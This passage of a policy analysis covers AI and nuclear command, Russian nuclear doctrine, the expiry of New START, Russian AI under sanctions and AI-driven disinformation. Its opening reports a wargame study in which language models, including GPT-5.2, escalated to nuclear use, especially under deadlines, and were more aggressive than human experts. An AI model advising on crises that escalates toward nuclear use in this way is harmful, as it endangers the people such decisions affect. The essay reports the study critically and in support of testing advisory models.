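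GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of those scenarios. Still, officials who tested an advisory model only without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave in a real crisis.

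The 95 percent figure is a share of games, not of the models' individual decisions. Payne ranks a threat of strategic nuclear attack above tactical nuclear use, so a game could apparently count because of a threat alone.

The rules rewarded escalation too. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, whereas real leaders would have to live with the destruction. No people played the same game for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

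Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently. He also writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are therefore poor evidence about how likely a nuclear war is, but they are a good reason to test any model that might advise a commander, especially under time pressure.

### The eight recommendations and what followed

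The authors of *Averting AI Armageddon* make eight recommendations, which CNAS lists in its press release. Three concern the American government's own knowledge and oversight:

- build expertise on AI and nuclear weapons, including how China and Russia approach them;
- develop the criteria for keeping humans in the loop;
- include AI in oversight and reviews of the US nuclear arsenal.

Another is to invest in AI that protects satellites and computer networks. The remaining four concern diplomacy:

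- include AI in talks on nuclear and other strategic risks, and include those risks in talks on AI;
- promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear arsenals and other strategic capabilities;
- consult allies on how AI affects extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons;
- pursue ways to reduce risks and manage crises with China and Russia.

The domestic measures are the easiest to start because Washington can act without any other country's consent. The authors expect difficulty with Beijing and Moscow, whose relations with the United States have worsened while their coordination with each other has grown. StratNews Global's summary of the report adds that both have hesitated to make binding agreements on military AI. Moscow has also been withdrawing from existing arms control agreements.

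Governments had already taken some steps in the recommended direction before CNAS published the report in February 2025. Biden and Xi had made their statement, and Congress had called for a human in the loop in Section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal year 2025. In June 2026, AI Frontiers still cited this agreement and this law as the barriers to autonomous nuclear decisions.

The month after the report came out, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. He also said that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making." His testimony supports the norm the authors want but gives no criteria for meeting it, and faster decisions could make human control harder. FAS was still calling for explicit guidelines and metrics in June 2025.

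Diplomacy on nuclear weapons themselves has deteriorated since then. With New START gone, the United States and Russia have no treaty limiting their strategic arsenals, and so no such treaty that they could extend with rules on AI.

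## What has Lokker argued about Russia's nuclear threats, its AI and its information operations?

Lokker's work on Russia is mostly about nuclear weapons and arms control. In *Assessing the Evolving Russian Nuclear Threat* (2023), he and his three co-authors argue that the war in Ukraine has weakened Russia's conventional forces, making the Kremlin rely more on its nuclear ones. In his solo essay of January 2025, he explains why Moscow was dismantling arms control at the same time.

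### Why a weaker army could mean earlier nuclear use

The 2023 argument starts with Russia's losses. By August of that year, the blog Oryx had counted 11,638 pieces of lost equipment, including 2,218 tanks. Russia had also lost many experienced soldiers and fired much of its stock of long-range precision missiles. The CNAS report predicted that sanctions and export controls would slow the rebuilding of these forces for five to ten years.

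A military in this condition has fewer options against NATO. Suppose Russia were fighting NATO and losing. A Russian commander with plenty of precision missiles could hit airfields and supply depots with conventional warheads, but one who had used up most of those missiles in Ukraine would run out of conventional options sooner and consider nuclear use earlier. Lokker and his co-authors think Russia might then use nuclear weapons either to beat a stronger opponent on the battlefield or to avoid losing to one.

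Cost also supports the argument. Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based strategic missiles, wrote in a Russian military journal in 2023 that nuclear weapons protect the country at a much lower cost than other defences. The authors also expected Moscow to feel more exposed because NATO was admitting Finland and Sweden and reinforcing its eastern members. They thought Putin might feel less secure in power as the costs of the war grew, although they could not tell how Yevgeny Prigozhin's failed mutiny in June 2023 had affected him.

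All this concerns a future war with NATO, but the authors read Russia's threats over Ukraine mainly as coercion, meant to limit Western aid, divide the alliance and keep it out of the fighting. When Putin publicly put his nuclear forces on higher alert at the start of the invasion, there was no evidence that their posture changed. He had made similar threats after annexing Crimea in 2014, when Russia held two strategic nuclear exercises instead of the usual one.

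Even threats that are only meant to coerce can be dangerous. Lokker and his co-authors found that Russian nuclear rhetoric had become more permissive and less consistent since the invasion, which made it harder for Washington and Moscow to identify each other's red lines. Talking about nuclear use on television and in speeches could also make the Russian public more willing to accept it, which would remove a possible restraint on the Kremlin.

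### What Russia has done since 2023

Russia's new nuclear doctrine of November 2024 fits the authors' argument well. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. Kristensen and colleagues report that the new version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The new doctrine also allows a nuclear response to a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that crosses the Russian border.

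Dimitri Minic, a historian at the French Institute of International Relations, reached a similar view from Russian military writings. In *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, Minic (2025) describes how, between 1993 and 2003, Russian military thinkers came to accept the first use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war. Russia raised its threshold for nuclear use again in 2010, partly because it had modernized its conventional forces. The link between conventional weakness and nuclear reliance therefore predates the war in Ukraine, which makes the 2023 forecast more believable.

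But a published doctrine is also a form of threat. Kristensen and colleagues cannot tell whether the Russian military has changed its plans for nuclear use, and only a war with NATO would show whether Moscow would use nuclear weapons earlier. Minic considers even a limited, demonstrative nuclear strike in Ukraine very unlikely. He thinks President Donald Trump's policy towards Russia has made one less likely still and may shorten the life of the new doctrine. He sees Moscow relying on bolder conventional measures, which suggests that it still has more non-nuclear options than the 2023 argument might imply.

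The 2023 CNAS report predicted that Russia would become more assertive with non-strategic nuclear weapons in particular, the shorter-range kind meant for a battlefield or a region. The record on this prediction is mixed. Russia has since helped Belarus prepare to host such weapons. A depot near the Belarusian town of Asipovichy has gained a four-layer security perimeter, air defences and a rail line that was nearly complete in March 2026, but Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence that warheads had arrived. Putin had announced his plans for Belarus in March 2023, seven months before the report came out, so the prediction partly extended a trend that had already begun.

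The number of these weapons has not jumped, although US Strategic Command predicted about five years ago that it would increase significantly. The command's estimate in March 2026 was "up to 2,000", the top of the range that American officials had been giving for years. Putin called in December 2024 for keeping non-strategic forces on constant alert, but it is unclear whether he meant the warheads or only the launchers. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps the two together.

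### Arms control as a way to put pressure on the West

In his January 2025 essay, Lokker describes how Russia gradually stopped participating in New START. It refused on-site inspections in the summer of 2022, cancelled a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission that November, and suspended its participation in February 2023. In November 2023 it also left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

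Lokker gives two reasons. One is that Moscow seems to regard the existing agreements as part of a Western-dominated order that it wants to overturn. He has good public evidence for this. In January 2023, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia would return to compliance only if the United States accepted the security guarantees Moscow had demanded in late 2021, before the invasion.

The other reason Lokker gives is coercion. The Kremlin assumes that Western governments tolerate less risk than it does, and Lokker thinks this assumption has some basis. By tying arms control to Ukraine, the Kremlin could present the collapse of the treaty as a consequence of helping Kyiv.

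Washington and Moscow had generally kept arms control separate from their other disputes, but Putin justified the suspension by citing American support for Ukraine. The arms control group Deep Cuts also describes this as a departure from past practice. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, likewise writes that Russia tried to use the treaty as leverage against American aid. The attempt achieved little. In November 2024, nearly two years after the suspension, the White House approved Ukrainian strikes inside Russia with American missiles.

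Lokker acknowledges that Russia still had some interest in limits. It notified the United States of ballistic missile launches, including that of the intermediate-range missile it fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and it wanted to keep American intermediate-range missiles out of Europe. Putin warned in February 2024 that the West was trying to exhaust Russia in an arms race, as he believes it did to the Soviet Union.

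Lokker sees some ways Russia could return to arms control negotiations. Sanctions and the cost of the war could leave it unable to afford a larger arsenal, giving it a reason to seek limits. China, and perhaps India, could press Moscow to talk. In the longer term, a successor to Putin might use arms control to repair Russia's reputation.

Until then, he advises NATO to prepare for a world without arms control with Russia, and to look for transparency and verification measures that work without Moscow's active help. Satellite observation of missile bases is one example. He also warns against conceding too much for a treaty. Shortly before Trump returned to office, Lokker worried that Trump might get a treaty by accepting Russian demands about European security, such as a freeze on talks about Ukraine joining NATO.

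### How New START ended

Events have supported Lokker's account of Russian motives better than his worry about Trump. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Washington rejected the offer rather than conceding too much in return.

New START's last days were confusing. Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, recounts that February 5, the day the treaty expired, began with a news report that the United States and Russia had agreed to act in good faith for six months while they discussed an update. Later that day, Trump announced that a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" would replace New START. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw called the old treaty a "bad deal".

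In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2025) makes a case for refusing that resembles Lokker's advice. He counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Putin, and objects to limits that Washington cannot verify, especially when it may soon face two nuclear peers. Without inspections, Russia's compliance was already hard to confirm. Lokker wrote that, by the latest American assessment, Russia was probably still within the limits. The State Department was less sure in its January 2025 report. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

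On the other side, Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, welcomed Trump's interest in a better treaty but favoured a one-year extension. Lokker's maxim that no deal is often better than a bad one makes the choice look easier than it is. The United States would have given up much less by accepting Putin's offer than by making a concession over Ukraine, but without inspections it could have verified little of Russia's compliance. The 2023 report had warned that Moscow might feign interest in arms control to divide NATO. Moscow could have offered limits without inspections for that reason, or because it sincerely wanted to avoid an arms race.

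Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, hold Russia mostly responsible for the end of New START. That is fair insofar as Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges, which left little to extend, but the United States made the final decision to refuse the limits. Kimball adds that the Trump administration promised a new era of arms control after the treaty expired but failed to engage constructively with Russia or China. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* argues that the expiry need not start an arms race or lead automatically to a massive American build-up.

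Lokker thought economic pressure might push Russia towards limits. Russia is under economic pressure. The Cipher Brief's *Why Russia’s War Effort Signals Strategic Decline* quotes an estimate that the Russian economy grew by only 0.6 percent in 2025. Putin made his offer that year, which is consistent with Lokker's idea but doesn't prove it, since the offer required little of Russia.

In 2023, Lokker and his co-authors expected a poorer Russia to rely more on nuclear weapons because they are cheap, but in 2025 he suggested that it might want to limit them. Both can be true if Moscow depends on the arsenal it has but cannot afford a race to enlarge it. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Russia, looking for a cheaper deterrent, had by 2018 dropped two missile programs that the START system covered and moved the money to weapons that no treaty covers. These included Poseidon,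 a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. If Moscow makes that choice again, economic pressure will lead it to build stranger weapons instead of negotiating.

The other routes look no more promising. China is enlarging its own arsenal, so it is poorly placed to urge restraint on Moscow, and Putin is still in power.

### Russia's new missiles are late

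In the CNAS summary of *Averting AI Armageddon*, Lokker and his co-authors say that Russia and China are both modernizing their nuclear arsenals while bringing AI into their militaries. China, however, is adding many new weapons, while Russia is mostly replacing Soviet ones.

The replacement is also going slowly. Russia planned to introduce the Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile, in 2018. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it flew successfully in April 2022, then failed repeatedly, and badly damaged its test silo in September 2024. Its next known success was on May 12, 2026. Burevestnik has failed nearly a dozen tests, and an attempt to recover one from the sea killed seven people, so it is doubtful that the missile is as cheap as supposed.

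Official Russian statements are a poor guide to progress on missile modernization. Karakaev announced in December 2025 that crews had loaded the last new Yars missile into a silo at Kozelsk, south-west of Moscow, but satellite images from March 2026 showed two silos there where construction had not begun. Russia has said since 2023 that the modernization of its land-based missiles is about 90 percent complete, and Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the war in Ukraine is taking up factory capacity.

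This complicates the 2023 argument, because the war gives Moscow a stronger reason to want nuclear weapons but also makes new ones harder to build. Moscow can still make threats without new missiles, since it has thousands of older warheads. Replacing single-warhead Topol-M missiles with Yars missiles, which can carry up to three warheads each, could also eventually add several hundred warheads to its force.

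### Russian AI under sanctions

Since Samuel Bendett published his CNAS study of Russian AI in 2024, Russian companies have begun building on Chinese models, and the Kremlin has become more directly involved in AI.

In November 2025 Putin announced a central headquarters to direct Russian AI and said that critical dependence on foreign systems was unacceptable. Russia still depends heavily on them. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, cites a Russian government-backed centre that puts the country three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Russia hopes to master production of 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030. The Russian company Delta Computers sells a "most powerful AI platform" that runs on Intel processors and holds up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators. Intel and Nvidia may not legally export these parts to Russia. The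 company's founder has admitted that it still uses foreign chips.

Russian AI developers also rely on foreign software. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes how T-Bank, one of the country's most technically advanced private companies, built its language models on Qwen, a family of open models from China's Alibaba. The bank says that starting from existing models saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch. Models from Yandex and Sber, two of the biggest Russian developers, are reportedly built on Chinese models too.

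Chinese help has limits, because Chinese chip factories fear American sanctions and have been unwilling to make Russian-designed processors. But Beijing cannot switch off an open model once a Russian company has downloaded it, so Russia's dependence on such models gives China less immediate control than supplying chips or cloud services would. *Averting AI Armageddon* raises concerns about growing coordination between Moscow and Beijing, and from that perspective a lasting technical partnership would be the larger concern. The Russia Program argues that the United States loses leverage over Russia as the two countries work more closely together.

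Sanctions hurt large models more than weapons, because a drone needs only a small chip to recognise a target. Sokolov, a Ukrainian analyst in Kyiv, describes the Russian V2U reconnaissance drone, which uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin module to navigate without satellite signals and coordinate with other drones. A source in the Russian defence industry told the state news agency TASS that all new drone models in the combat zone could lock onto a target and steer themselves to it. The source had reason to exaggerate, but the components that Ukrainians have recovered make the general trend credible.

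It is less clear how Russia will use AI in its nuclear forces. In December 2025 the Kremlin finalized an armaments program for 2027 to 2036 that includes AI in strategic nuclear forces, command systems and air defence. Sokolov sees a danger of experiments with AI in nuclear command, but the plan could also cover much more limited uses. His example, Poseidon, would have to cross an ocean without a crew, and software that steers it after launch is different from software that advises on whether to launch. Using AI for maintenance or camouflage would also fall under "strategic nuclear forces". Russia has made no public promise of human control like the one Presidents Biden and Xi made, which makes it even harder for outsiders to judge its plans.

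Russia's lag could make these systems more dangerous, since a military that fears falling behind may field software before testing it properly. The lag could equally delay the systems. Russia's doctrine is a more immediate problem because it permits a nuclear response to attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt its nuclear forces. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a shared communications network might meet that condition.

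### Information operations

Lokker does not appear to have published any study of Russian AI under sanctions or of AI-enabled disinformation. His closest work is a January 29, 2025 article on how Russia tries to weaken the Western-led order. Johnston and Lokker's *Russia Wants a New World Order* mentions AI once, as an example of a problem that a divided world would struggle to manage.

Russia tells countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that Western sanctions have blocked its exports of grain and fertilizer, and it denounces Western "neo-colonialism". Johnston and Lokker think this message appeals to those countries because it draws on real grievances. The countries have little say in the UN Security Council or the International Monetary Fund, and many see a double standard in how the West has treated the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. In Europe, Johnston and Lokker write, Russia organises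 sabotage and supports far-right politicians.

Johnston and Lokker want Western governments to address the charge of hypocrisy and expose Russia's contradictions. For instance, Russia failed to help its ally Armenia in the Second Karabakh War because it prioritized its economic ties with Azerbaijan. Detecting fake accounts or AI-written articles would not address the grievances that Johnston and Lokker describe.

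Others have studied the use of AI in information operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, Hanhijärvi (2026) finds that influence networks linked to Russia and China have used AI since at least 2022 to produce more content, more cheaply, and to tailor it to its audience. The Russian networks mostly use publicly available tools because they cannot spend much on developing their own. Chip shortages therefore restrict them less than they restrict Russian AI developers.

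RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* examines online conversations in these networks, which include pro-Russian hackers and channels affiliated with the Wagner mercenary group. Members share practical advice, recruit people with technical skills and boast about AI's power to flood opponents with material. They also fear that Western control of the technology could turn Russian opinion against the state. Their boasts are weak evidence of success, since people who sell or run influence campaigns have good reason to exaggerate their abilities.
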